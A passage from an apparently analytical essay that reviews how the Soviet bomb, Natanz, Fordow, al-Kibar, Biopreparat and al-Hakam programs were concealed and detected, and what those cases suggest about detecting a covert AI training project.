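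The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which wrote the forecasts, didn't believe it. Its analysts had estimated Soviet uranium reserves from prewar geological surveys, and the estimates were too small for such a program. They also assumed that Western export controls were leaving Soviet laboratories badly short of equipment. A June 1947 report acknowledged that the calcium pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded from the reserve estimates that the Soviets could have at most a small pilot reactor. The Soviets were already mining usable ore in the Urals that the surveys had missed.

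The analysts trusted their estimate of what the Soviets could obtain over direct evidence of what they were using. An analyst of AI could make the same mistake by assuming that export controls have capped a country's supply of chips and dismissing signs of a bigger cluster. Steury reports that one of the CIA's own scientists blamed hubris, and also suggests that analysts trained as physicists and engineers were not used to weighing reports from secret sources. Those reports also conflicted. The CIA director's July 1948 memorandum to the president, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, mentioned that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in 1947.

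### How far off the forecasts were

The Soviets tested their first bomb on 29 August 1949. Over the previous three years, the CIA's forecasts had become more precise but less accurate.

| Date of forecast | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | Not given |
| December 1947 | 1951 | Not given, but doubtful before 1953 |
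| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The most probable date was almost four years too late, although the Wilson Center puts the error at nearly three years. The earliest date was about ten months too late. The CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months", which was a fair description only of the error in the earliest date. British intelligence, which also reasoned from uranium supplies, had forecast January 1951.

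Besides misjudging the uranium, the American analysts had used their own project to estimate how long the Soviets would need. But the Soviets had German help, stolen designs and information that the Americans had published after the war. They also knew that a bomb would work, which the Americans had not known until they tested one. Followers can be faster than pioneers for these reasons, so an analyst who uses the leading companies' history to estimate how long a hidden AI project will take should allow for a faster pace.

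### The air samples of September 1949

American intelligence learned of the first Soviet nuclear test from radioactive particles in the air. In 1947 General Eisenhower had made the Army Air Force responsible for detecting foreign nuclear explosions, and an interim network of stations and flights was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. On 3 September a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried filters designed to catch radioactive particles. Technicians in Alaska checked the filters with a large Geiger counter and found traces of radioactivity. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111.

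The Air Force sent up more planes, and the British flew sampling missions north of Scotland after a warning from Washington. The US Navy had been collecting rainwater in Alaska and Washington, D.C., and found fission products in it. A contractor and the Los Alamos laboratory analyzed the debris separately and agreed that it came from a recent nuclear explosion. Meteorologists traced the air masses back to an explosion between 27 and 29 August. The chemical analysis also showed that the bomb had used plutonium surrounded by uranium. On 20 September the CIA's forecasters, who had lost touch with the scientific side of intelligence, issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. President Truman announced the test on 23 September, 25 days after it happened.

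Stalin's government wanted to keep the test secret to avoid giving the Americans a reason to speed up their own weapons program, and did not know the Americans could detect it. If the Soviets had been ready a year earlier, the detection network would not yet have existed.

These two cases give little evidence that employing many people exposes a secret. Hundreds of thousands of workers on each side knew almost nothing that a foreign government could use. A few scientists and technicians who understood the work leaked the American secret, and the Soviets revealed theirs by exploding a bomb in the open air. An AI project also needs people who understand it, and they could leak it too, but it probably has no equivalent of the bomb test. A finished model gives off nothing that a plane could collect, and its owner can keep it on a few disks. The model itself would reveal the project to rivals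 only if the owner used it against them, sold access to it or boasted about it.

### What compartmentalization cost

Secrecy interfered with the work from the start. Several physicists, including Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, objected to joining a laboratory run by the military, and Groves had to agree to a letter promising that Los Alamos would remain civilian through 1943, according to *The Manhattan Project*. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on who at Los Alamos and the Chicago laboratory could exchange information, and barred any exchange about production reactors, weapons or schedules. Oppenheimer and Edward Teller soon worried that Los Alamos had too little contact with the other sites. Edward Condon, a physicist from Westinghouse, left Los Alamos after a month because he thought the secrecy policy was like working "with three hands tied behind your back".

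Leo Szilard, one of the physicists who had first pushed for the project, told Congress after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. That is about half the length of the Army's whole wartime effort. He said scientists could have realized much sooner that they could make enough uranium 235 for a weapon if the facts they needed had not been in different compartments. Nobody can check the figure, and Szilard was among the policy's harshest critics. On another occasion, he said that important matters gradually leaked between compartments anyway, which would have limited the damage. James Franck, another physicist on the project, conceded that the Army had to be strict but said the policy had wasted talent and "precious time".

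Groves thought that compartmentalization made people more efficient by keeping them to their own jobs. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) emphasizes that he also saw the scientists' contribution as one of many that the project depended on. His view of compartmentalization is easier to accept for Oak Ridge, where a valve operator did not need to know nuclear physics, than for research. But even there, workers who never saw a result of their labor became demoralized, and managers tried to compensate with sports, including ten softball leagues with 81 teams.

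As a compromise, Oppenheimer set up a weekly colloquium for the scientific staff at Los Alamos, over the initial objections of Groves and other military leaders. Ben Diven, who attended, recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *Innovation Through Teamwork* that several hundred people could come and that Oppenheimer insisted they could discuss everything. The laboratory designed two kinds of bomb in under three years, and its scientists thought the open discussions helped. Soviet espionage also did the most harm at Los Alamos, but the laboratory had the most to steal, and the spies might have done nearly as well without the colloquium.

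## How Natanz and al-Kibar were hidden and found

The Soviet Union built its closed cities before satellites could photograph them and before international inspectors had any right to visit. When Iran and Syria began building secret nuclear sites around 2001, private companies were selling satellite pictures, and both countries had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and agreed to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and admit its inspectors. Even so, Iran had begun fitting out an enrichment plant at Natanz before inspectors first saw it, and Syria had nearly finished a reactor at al-Kibar before any other government recognized it as one.

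### What Iran was building

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind of atom that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need up to about 5%, and bombs usually need around 90%. Iran chose to enrich uranium, or raise that share, with centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift to the outside. The same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so Iran could admit to having them and still leave their purpose in dispute. Similarly, the same chips can train an AI model or serve customers.

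Iran began its centrifuge program in 1985, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004), which summarizes two years of inspections. Around 1987 it obtained centrifuge drawings through a clandestine supply network, and in the mid-1990s it received a duplicate set and parts for 500 machines. The scientists worked at the Tehran Nuclear Research Centre until 1995, when they moved to a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company, a Tehran firm that belonged to Iran's atomic energy organization. The IAEA inspected a reactor at the research center but had no obvious reason to visit an electrical company. Iran later said the scientists first fed uranium gas into a centrifuge at the workshop in 1999.

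In 2001 Iran started building two plants at Natanz, in the desert south of Tehran. One was a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges. The other was a commercial plant for more than 50,000, which Iran put in underground halls. The opposition group that later exposed the site said officials had passed it off as a project to stop the desert from spreading. Commercial satellites photographed the halls in late 2002, while the pits were still open. After workers roofed the halls and covered them with earth, nobody could tell from above how many machines were inside. Burial also protects a plant from bombs, so the digging alone did not prove that Iran wanted to hide anything.

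Keeping Natanz secret may not have broken Iran's agreement with the IAEA. Under the rules in force since 1976, Iran did not have to send design information on a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. The IAEA's June 2003 report faulted Iran mainly for not declaring about 1,800 kilograms of uranium compounds it imported in 1991 or what it later did with them.

### An opposition group names the site

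In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that wanted to overthrow the Iranian government, disclosed the secret sites at Natanz and Arak (Andrews and Chamberlain, *The IAEA and Iran*, 2004). It described Natanz as a place for making nuclear fuel. That December the Institute for Science and International Security, a private research group in Washington, published commercial satellite pictures of Natanz and concluded that it was a centrifuge plant.

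Analysts still disagree about whether the exiles discovered Natanz or only made public what intelligence services already knew. The exiles credited their own sources inside Iran. The American arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis has argued that US intelligence was already watching the site, and some journalists have reported that Israel passed the information to the exiles. No government has released documents that would settle the matter. Iran's rivals therefore became suspicious in August 2002 or earlier.

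The disclosure mattered even if the services already knew, because it gave the IAEA a public claim to put to Iran. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, raised it with Iran's vice president in September 2002. They agreed on a visit in October, which Iran postponed until 21 February 2003. During the visit Iran declared both plants for the first time and let ElBaradei see them. The pilot plant already held more than 100 centrifuge casings.

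The exiles had an interest in making Iran look bad, which is a reason to check such a tip but not to ignore it. Inspectors also visited an industrial complex at Kolahdouz in 2003 in response to press and other public reports, and saw no sign of enrichment there.

### Particles that did not fit the story

Iran now admitted that the plants existed but gave a misleading account of how it had come to build them. It said that its engineers had started in 1997, worked from published papers and computer simulations, and never put uranium into a centrifuge. IAEA specialists who examined the program in June 2003 recognized an early European design and judged that Iran could not have got that far without testing centrifuges on uranium gas, according to the IAEA's August 2003 report.

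Inspectors also checked the cylinders of uranium gas that Iran had imported in 1991 and found that one was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials said 1.9 kilograms had escaped through leaking valves, and later blamed summer heat as well. In October they admitted scientists had used the gas to test centrifuges at Kalaye Electric.

The most telling evidence came from environmental sampling. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and laboratories search the cloth for microscopic specks of uranium and measure their share of uranium-235. In spring 2003 inspectors sampled the Natanz pilot plant before Iran brought in any uranium, to set a baseline for later comparisons. Laboratories found particles of highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), though Iran had declared none.

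Iran said in August that the particles must have arrived on imported centrifuge parts. This was plausible, but it meant Iran could no longer claim to have developed the machines by itself. At the same meetings, officials conceded that the program began in 1985 and that they had received drawings through a foreign intermediary.

Iran resisted longer over Kalaye Electric. In February 2003 it declined to let inspectors visit or take samples there. In March it let them into part of the site but kept them out of one building, saying that it was a storeroom and that nobody had the keys. Inspectors saw the whole workshop in May but could not take samples until August, by which time Iran had renovated much of it. Laboratories still found particles of low and highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declared inventory.

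In September the IAEA's board gave Iran until the end of October to explain itself. In October, Iranian officials told inspectors that they had scrapped the centrifuges from the Kalaye workshop. On 21 October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges with uranium there. According to the IAEA's November 2003 report, the machines had been in storage elsewhere in Tehran, and inspectors examined them at Natanz at the end of October. Iran had no detailed technical reports on the tests to show the inspectors, but the head of the research gave them his personal notebooks to examine.

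The particles showed that Iran's declarations were incomplete, but they did not show that Iran had made highly enriched uranium. Some were up to about 70% uranium-235, which looked like evidence that Iran was making material for a bomb. But the IAEA traced the parts to Pakistan, and the contamination appeared to match uranium enriched there (Los Angeles Times, 2004). The supplier was the smuggling ring of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist who later admitted selling enrichment technology to Iran. After taking about 300 samples, the IAEA judged in November 2004 that the results tended to support Iran's explanation for much of the contamination, though it was still investigating other contamination.

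The inspectors learned less at Lashkar Ab'ad, a laboratory where Iran had tried to enrich uranium with lasers. Iranian officials described it as a former center for research on laser fusion and spectroscopy, and this cover explained most of the equipment. When inspectors arrived in August 2003, they saw nothing directly related to enrichment, because Iran had dismantled the relevant equipment in May and moved it to a warehouse at an agricultural and medical research center. Iran admitted that the site had been a pilot plant only in October, when it changed its policy. Visiting a site that its owner has had months to clear can falsely reassure an analyst.

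### Fordow, the second attempt

In February 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule that required it to tell the IAEA about a new plant as soon as it decided to build one. In 2007 Iran announced that it was returning to the 180-day rule, but the IAEA said Iran could not do this on its own. By then Iran was building a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom.

Iran told the IAEA about its enrichment plant at Fordow in a short letter on 21 September 2009. Four days later the leaders of the United States, France and Britain denounced the plant in Pittsburgh, and American officials said they had known about it for several years. Most observers concluded that Iran wrote the letter because it had learned the secret was out. The plant had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power reactor but enough to make material for a bomb. President Obama said its size and configuration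 were inconsistent with a peaceful program.

Iran said that it took over the Fordow site in the second half of 2007 as a backup in case of attack, but the IAEA had commercial satellite pictures showing construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Tunnels alone did not show what Iran planned to put in them, and Iran could claim that the early digging had served another purpose. Governments have not said publicly what led them to identify the plant. Studying Natanz probably helped, since by 2006 they knew which organizations and officials to follow.

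Secrecy and burial did not protect either plant in the end. The United States bombed both Natanz and Fordow in June 2025.

### A reactor disguised as a box

Syria's reactor stood near the Euphrates in the country's eastern desert, at a site known as al-Kibar in most accounts and Dair Alzour in the IAEA's. The reactor was gas-cooled with a graphite core, a type that runs on natural uranium and turns some of it into plutonium for bombs. The only similar reactor built in recent decades was North Korea's at Yongbyon, so analysts were familiar with the Syrian reactor's outline.

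American officials explained in *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008) that the Syrians hid the reactor building's outline with curtain walls and a false roof, which left a plain, nearly square building. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) confirmed the added sections from a photograph and found that much of the building was below ground. The reactor had no cooling tower because pumps would have brought water from the river and a pipe would have returned it downstream. Syria had also buried the high-voltage equipment that supplied the site, so no power lines led to it.

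The al-Kibar reactor lacked the visible security, such as fences, guard posts and anti-aircraft guns, that would normally mark a site of such value. *The Destruction of Al Kibar* (Oleson, 2019) describes this as part of the deception. It also fits with how few Syrians knew about the reactor, since commanders could not send air defenses to a site they had never heard of. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* summarizes the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman's account, in which trusted motorcycle couriers carried messages about secret projects in sealed envelopes and even senior military officers knew nothing.

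Syria could do without these ordinary signs because the reactor needed little from outside. It would have generated no electricity, and it needed power mainly for its pumps. A hidden AI cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts continuously, which is much harder to hide.

### What the photographs settled

American officials had been collecting information on nuclear cooperation between North Korea and Syria since 2001. They thought it had probably begun as early as 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. Oleson writes that in spring 2004 the US National Security Agency noticed an unusual number of telephone calls between Pyongyang and al-Kibar and passed the lead to Israel. American satellites picked up the large building there in 2006, but analysts did not identify it as nuclear at the time.

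US officials concluded that the building at al-Kibar was a reactor only in spring 2007, after Israel shared photographs taken on the ground and inside it. According to several later accounts, Mossad had copied them from a computer belonging to the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. The photographs showed the building before the Syrians had finished disguising it. US officials compared one with a picture of Yongbyon, which showed a similar arrangement of vertical tube openings in the top of the reactor. Michigan Public (2008) described another, in which the head of the Yongbyon fuel plant posed in Syria with the head of the Syrian commission. The pictures showed the reactor, which a false roof hid from satellites, and one of the foreigners who had probably helped with it.

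Israel bombed the al-Kibar building on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Neither Israel nor the United States said publicly what the building had been. US officials later told The Washington Times (2008) that they had kept quiet for seven months to avoid provoking Syria into retaliating. Israel took official responsibility only in 2018. A rival's public silence therefore doesn't show analysts outside government that it has failed to notice a hidden project.

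On 24 April 2008 US officials showed some of the photographs to Congress and the press. Jeffrey Lewis's blog, Arms Control Wonk, had nicknamed the building the "Box-on-the-Euphrates", and its post *First Evidence BoE Was a Reactor* (2008) responded to reports of the pictures with "Well, finally, some evidence." AFP's *Atomic expert questions US claim over Syrian reactor* (2008) reported an objection from an expert close to the IAEA, who said the pictures showed only raw construction and none of the piping that a plutonium reactor needs. The objection was reasonable, since the US had released only a handful of pictures, had an interest in the case, and had made faulty claims about Iraqi weapons five years earlier.

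The officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor and, according to NTI, medium confidence that North Korea had helped to build it. Even with photographs from inside the building, they were less sure that it was part of a weapons program, partly because Syria had no known plant for separating plutonium, as The Jerusalem Post reported.

### What inspectors could still find

Inspectors reached al-Kibar in June 2008, nine months after the strike. In the seven weeks after the strike, the Syrians had taken away equipment, demolished the remains of the building, buried them and leveled the ground. Syria told the inspectors that the site had been a military installation connected with missiles.

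The inspectors checked this story against the site's plumbing. Syria said that the pumps had supplied a civilian water treatment plant five kilometers away, but satellite pictures showed no connection to that plant before the bombing. Syria added one afterward and removed parts of the pipe that returned water to the river. The pumps could have cooled a reactor producing 25 megawatts of heat, about the size of the one at Yongbyon, and a missile building would not have needed them. Syria also argued that the area had too little electricity for a reactor, but inspectors found the buried power equipment.

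Syria's purchasing records did not match its account either. Its atomic energy commission had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that improves the radiation shielding of concrete. The commission said the barite was for hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The commission also stopped deliveries after the bombing. The IAEA could not prove the barite was meant for nuclear buildings, but an innocent buyer would probably have given one consistent explanation.

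Soil and other samples from the site contained particles of processed natural uranium, along with graphite and stainless steel. Syria said the uranium came from the Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this unlikely because of the particles' shape and distribution. The graphite and steel added little evidence, since the graphite grains were too small for a purity test and the steel could have had other uses.

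Syria refused any further visits to the site. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The agency explained that absolute proof is impossible in such cases and that it has to draw reasonable inferences from all the available information. It reached its judgment four years after the United States and Israel reached theirs. The IAEA's judgment was somewhat more cautious, although it was based on independent samples as well as pictures from governments. The agency could not assess three other sites that might have been connected.

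### Dates and sources

| Site | Start | First suspicion and its source | Confidence and its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Construction in 2001, in a program begun in 1985 | August 2002 at the latest, from an opposition group | February 2003, from Iran's declaration and the IAEA's visit |
| Kalaye Electric | Centrifuge work from 1995 | By February 2003, from published reports | September and October 2003, from particles and then Iran's admission |
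| Fordow | 2006 or 2007, or perhaps earlier | Not public, though US officials said they had known for several years | September 2009, from Iran's letter and the Western announcement |
| Al-Kibar | About 2001 | 2004, from telephone intercepts, then 2006, from satellites | Spring 2007 for the US and Israel, from photographs; May 2011 for the IAEA, from its investigation |

Detection took about six years for al-Kibar. For Iran, it took about 18 years from the start of the centrifuge program but at most two from the start of construction at Natanz. Research in a workshop was much easier to hide than a large building, and Iran's rivals had little idea how far the research had gone until the building exposed it.

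The digging at Natanz and Fordow and the large building at al-Kibar were visible from outside, which gave analysts a place to look but did not establish what was there. People who knew the work or had access to it provided the tip about Natanz and, willingly or not, the photographs of al-Kibar. This evidence mattered most in convincing governments that the unusual sites were nuclear. Telephone intercepts also depended on people, since the North Koreans and the Syrians had to talk to each other.

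The IAEA's right to inspect let inspectors weigh a cylinder, question the engineers and swab a workbench, then compare the results with a signed declaration. Inspections worked only after somebody else had named the site. The right was also limited, because Iran could argue that it had no duty to open Kalaye Electric and gave way only under pressure from the IAEA's board.

### Why computation cannot be sampled

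An analyst of AI can expect help from the first two kinds of evidence. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that making bomb material produces detectable emissions or needs large facilities, while weapon assembly can take place in small laboratories. Training a frontier model also needs a large facility. Its emissions reveal less, because a chip training a secret model gives off much the same heat as one running a bank's software.

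Enriched uranium makes good evidence because enrichment changes its share of uranium-235. Natural uranium has the same share almost everywhere, so a particle with 54% must have come from an enrichment plant. Washing or painting a room may remove some particles but cannot make the rest look like natural uranium. Particles at Kalaye Electric survived a renovation, and others stayed on imported parts shipped across borders.

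Computation leaves no comparable trace on a chip. When a training run ends, the operator can clear the memory and give the chip to a customer, and no known test of the hardware would show what the chip had computed the month before. Evidence of the run may survive in logs, saved copies of the model, electricity records and the memories of the staff. The finished model is also evidence, but an inspector would have to find it. The owner can also delete or alter files, and an inspector who has never seen the originals would have trouble noticing.

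Photographs would also be weaker evidence of a covert AI project. The pictures from al-Kibar were decisive because a reactor's shape shows what it does. An expert might count the chips and identify their model from a picture taken inside a data center, but the racks would look the same whatever they were running.

Sampling also depended on Iran's list of declared material, which inspectors needed to tell whether a particle was out of place. AI has no such list, and even if it did, training leaves no residue to check against it. Inspectors would have to be present during a run or rely on records that the owner could not alter. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors got their samples six months after first asking and still found uranium. In a data center, six months would be long enough for the owner to finish the training run, copy the model elsewhere and rent out every chip to real customers.

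## How Biopreparat and al-Hakam hid weapons work inside civilian industry

A fermenter is a steel tank in which microbes multiply in warm nutrient broth. Vaccine makers need fermenters, and so does a state that wants to make a tonne of anthrax. Like an AI chip, a fermenter can be used for civilian or weapons work, because its operator can sterilize it and start on a different product the next week.

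The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union signed in April 1972, banned making biological agents for weapons but allowed work on vaccines, medicines and defense. Whether a plant was legal depended largely on what its owner meant to do with it, and the treaty created no inspectorate, so it gave analysts little help in identifying violations. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons program inside a pharmaceutical organization called Biopreparat, and Iraq hid much of its own inside al-Hakam, a factory that supposedly made animal feed.

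### A drug maker founded by secret decree

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes two edicts on biotechnology that the Soviet leadership issued in the early 1970s. The first, a top-secret edict from 1971, ordered the creation of Biopreparat and gave high priority to modern biotechnology for military use. The second, in 1974, called for faster progress in biotechnology for medicine, farming and industry. These civilian aims were real, though not the only ones, and they gave the country's new laboratories and fermenters a legitimate purpose.

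Zilinskas, who inspected Iraqi plants for the United Nations in 1994, based much of his account on a history he wrote with the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg. Several former Biopreparat scientists they interviewed credited the program to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo and wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The remark may be apocryphal, but if his colleagues understood him correctly, the weapons were partly a way to pay for civilian science. In that case, an outsider who met biologists sincerely interested in civilian research at these institutes would not have been deceived about their motives.

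Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 Soviet institutes and plants worked on biological weapons under the cover of the Academy of Sciences, the agriculture and health ministries and Biopreparat, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. A presentation on the Leitenberg and Zilinskas book at the University of Maryland (2013) counts only about eight Biopreparat weapons facilities, so most of the sites belonged to the other bodies. Biopreparat also made real medicines, vaccines and pesticides. Nobody outside Russia can reliably say what share of its work was civilian because the official archives remain closed, as FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes.

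Even an accurate figure for output might have misled an analyst. Biopreparat's plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, but was meant to do so only if Moscow gave the order. In peacetime a visitor would have found mostly spare capacity, which civilian factories also have.

People heard different accounts of Biopreparat's work depending on their role. Outsiders heard that it was a civilian enterprise. Former scientists have said that employees who could see that their work was secret were told they were defending the country against germ attack. Scientists who knew they were making weapons had to attend KGB briefings, where officers told them that the United States had never really stopped its own program, which President Nixon had in fact ended in 1969. In the Soviet version, American officials had closed the military laboratories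 and moved the work into universities and private companies, which is close to what the Soviet Union itself was doing. According to FAS, a covert American disinformation campaign in the late 1960s had falsely implied that a secret US program existed, and may have strengthened the Soviet belief that the work had continued.

Few people were cleared to know the whole plan. Even Biopreparat's managers did not learn how the army meant to use the weapons, so a manager recruited as a spy could have confirmed that the program existed but not its wartime purpose.

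### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals that was closed to foreigners. A military microbiology institute stood in the south of the city, inside a base called Compound 19. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001), a collection of declassified documents, reports that former program staff later said maintenance workers had failed to replace a vent filter.

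The first report appeared that October in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. The CIA said there was too little evidence to blame a weapons site. American analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense minister. In early 1980 the CIA called the evidence for a weapons accident circumstantial but "compelling".

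The Soviet government replied that people had eaten tainted meat. This explanation was plausible because anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, sheep and cattle south of Sverdlovsk had died of it that spring, and posters in the city had warned residents about uninspected meat.

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, was the best-known Western scientist to find the story credible. When the CIA asked him to review its evidence, he doubted it because much of it was second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who had been living in Sverdlovsk that April had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson had also helped to discredit an American accusation that Soviet allies were spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. In 1986 he met Soviet physicians in Moscow and told US officials that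 their account "seemed to hang together". Two of the physicians came to the United States in 1988 and presented 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 skin infections. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible" and told a Senate hearing in 1989 that the evidence supported it.

The CIA was unconvinced and subtitled its 1988 report "The Deception Continues". Most of the dead were men, which the Soviet speakers had explained by saying that the head of a household got the largest portion of meat and that drinking had damaged men's stomachs.

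Meselson also kept asking to visit. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city in 1992, and some of its members returned in 1993. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so the researchers pieced the outbreak together from a government list of families due compensation, names on gravestones, interviews with relatives and notes that pathologists had made at 42 autopsies. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) maps where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Sixty of them fell within a strip about 4 kilometers long, running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

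The researchers worked out the date from five army reservists who lived and worked outside the strip but had attended classes at a base next to Compound 19, starting on Monday, 2 April. Archived weather data showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day but rarely during the rest of the month. The first person fell ill on 4 April, and the first livestock deaths with a confirmed diagnosis came on 5 April, which fits a single cloud better than an outbreak that began in animals. The autopsies also showed that the victims had inhaled the spores, as Meselson (1993) had already reported in *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic*.

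The American analysts had been right about the cause, but some of their supporting evidence was wrong. The CIA had thought it significant that the Soviets used soldiers almost exclusively to deal with the outbreak, but the 1994 study found that the military took little or no part in the public health work. Because the deaths went on for weeks, the analysts had also assumed that the later victims had eaten contaminated meat. The study attributed the later deaths to slow infections, the longest of which took 43 days to produce symptoms.

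The 1994 study left the compound's purpose open. It estimated the release at between a few milligrams and nearly a gram, which a defensive research laboratory might have had. In 1986 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had put the release at up to 10 kilograms, which would have pointed to large-scale production. William Patrick, a veteran of the old American weapons program, said he and other experts "hooted" at the lower estimate. Even after fieldwork had traced the spores to one base on one day, the evidence that the base made weapons came mainly from people who had worked in the Soviet program.

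### Pasechnik, Alibek and the visits

In late October 1989 (March, according to Zilinskas), Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He described a network of institutes developing genetically engineered germs, and the British shared his account with the United States. His defection came about eighteen years after the secret edict and ten after Sverdlovsk had made Western governments suspicious. The Reagan administration had accused the Soviet Union of running a large germ warfare program throughout the 1980s, and its accusations turned out to be understated.

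Soviet officials knew what Pasechnik could reveal. Internal papers published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show them debating what to do. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry suggested telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that any exchange would contradict the government's earlier statements, and the ministry withdrew the idea within a day. The American and British ambassadors protested in Moscow on 14 May. The next day the Politburo member in charge of military industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective account of the program. In August the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, met his American counterpart with talking points that read "We have no biological weapons."

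British and American experts visited several institutes in January 1991. They already had Pasechnik's description of what the institutes did, but they left even more suspicious. The Soviets still denied everything. In 1992 Kanatjan Alibekov, the deputy director of Biopreparat, emigrated to the United States and became Ken Alibek. He had spent seventeen years in the organization, and in his memoir, *Biohazard*, he says he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of its work.

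Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first post-Soviet president, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the American accusations were correct, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the epidemic. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to let one another's experts visit non-military sites, and visits followed in 1993 and 1994. The agreement then stalled over access to the Russian military institutes, which remain closed. Russian officials later resumed their denials. In 1998 a general in the defense ministry said that Compound 19 had held only a few ampoules of anthrax for testing vaccines, and Zilinskas reports that under Vladimir Putin senior officials have described the whole program as defensive.

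### Al-Hakam

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its chemical, biological and long-range missile programs and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that it did. UNSCOM's inspectors could enter buildings, which nobody had been able to do in the Soviet Union before 1991. Iraq at first denied having biological weapons. It described al-Hakam, a factory in the desert, as a plant for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. Iraq had started mass-producing anthrax there in 1989, and the inspectors took four years to establish the plant's role, according to the Middle East Policy Council.

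In April 1994, a team of 21 experts visited 30 biological sites in Iraq. Their internal report wrongly concluded that al-Hakam could not make weapons because it lacked proper containment, the sealed rooms and filtered air that keep dangerous germs away from workers. The report also said that UNSCOM now knew everything about Iraq's biological activities. This account comes from a book by Tim Trevan, a former UNSCOM official, as summarized in the draft chronology *Iraq and Chemical & Biological Warfare* (Guthrie and Perry Robinson, 2007). The report infuriated UNSCOM's own analysts and some of the inspectors on the team. That conclusion about al-Hakam depended on the assumption that Iraq would protect its workers as a Western laboratory does, but a government that was cheating on a UN resolution had little reason to.

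That autumn UNSCOM instead reviewed everything it had learned and attempted a material balance, comparing the equipment and growth medium (nutrients for bacteria) that Iraq had acquired with what Iraq could account for. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, the review strengthened the suspicion that al-Hakam made biological agents.

Hospital laboratories use small amounts of growth medium to identify the germ infecting a patient. Iraq had imported around 40 tonnes. Inspectors found 22 tonnes unused at several sites, and Iraq said that its hospitals had consumed the other 20. The inspectors rejected this because hospitals would not have used such types or amounts for diagnosis, according to The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. The missing quantity suited industrial fermentation. Down To Earth's *Unveiling the horrors* (1995) puts it at 17 tonnes, but the argument holds with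 either figure. Some of the equipment at al-Hakam also had design features that made no sense for producing animal feed. Nasir Hindawi, a former head of the weapons program, said in 2003 that his superiors had told him to call the plant peaceful and that "the inspectors were not fooled". By early 1995, UNSCOM as a whole did not believe the cover story.

### The order of events in 1995

The dates in the United Nations inspectors' report, *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), show a more complicated sequence of events than the many accounts that credit General Hussein Kamel with exposing Iraq's program. Kamel had run much of Iraq's weapons work and fled to Jordan in August 1995.

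| Date in 1995 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 July | Iraq admits that it had an offensive program and produced biological agents, but denies putting them into weapons |
| 17 July | Saddam Hussein threatens to end cooperation unless the Security Council moves toward lifting sanctions |
| 4 August | Iraq hands over what it calls a complete disclosure, still denying weapons |
| 7 August | Kamel leaves Baghdad |
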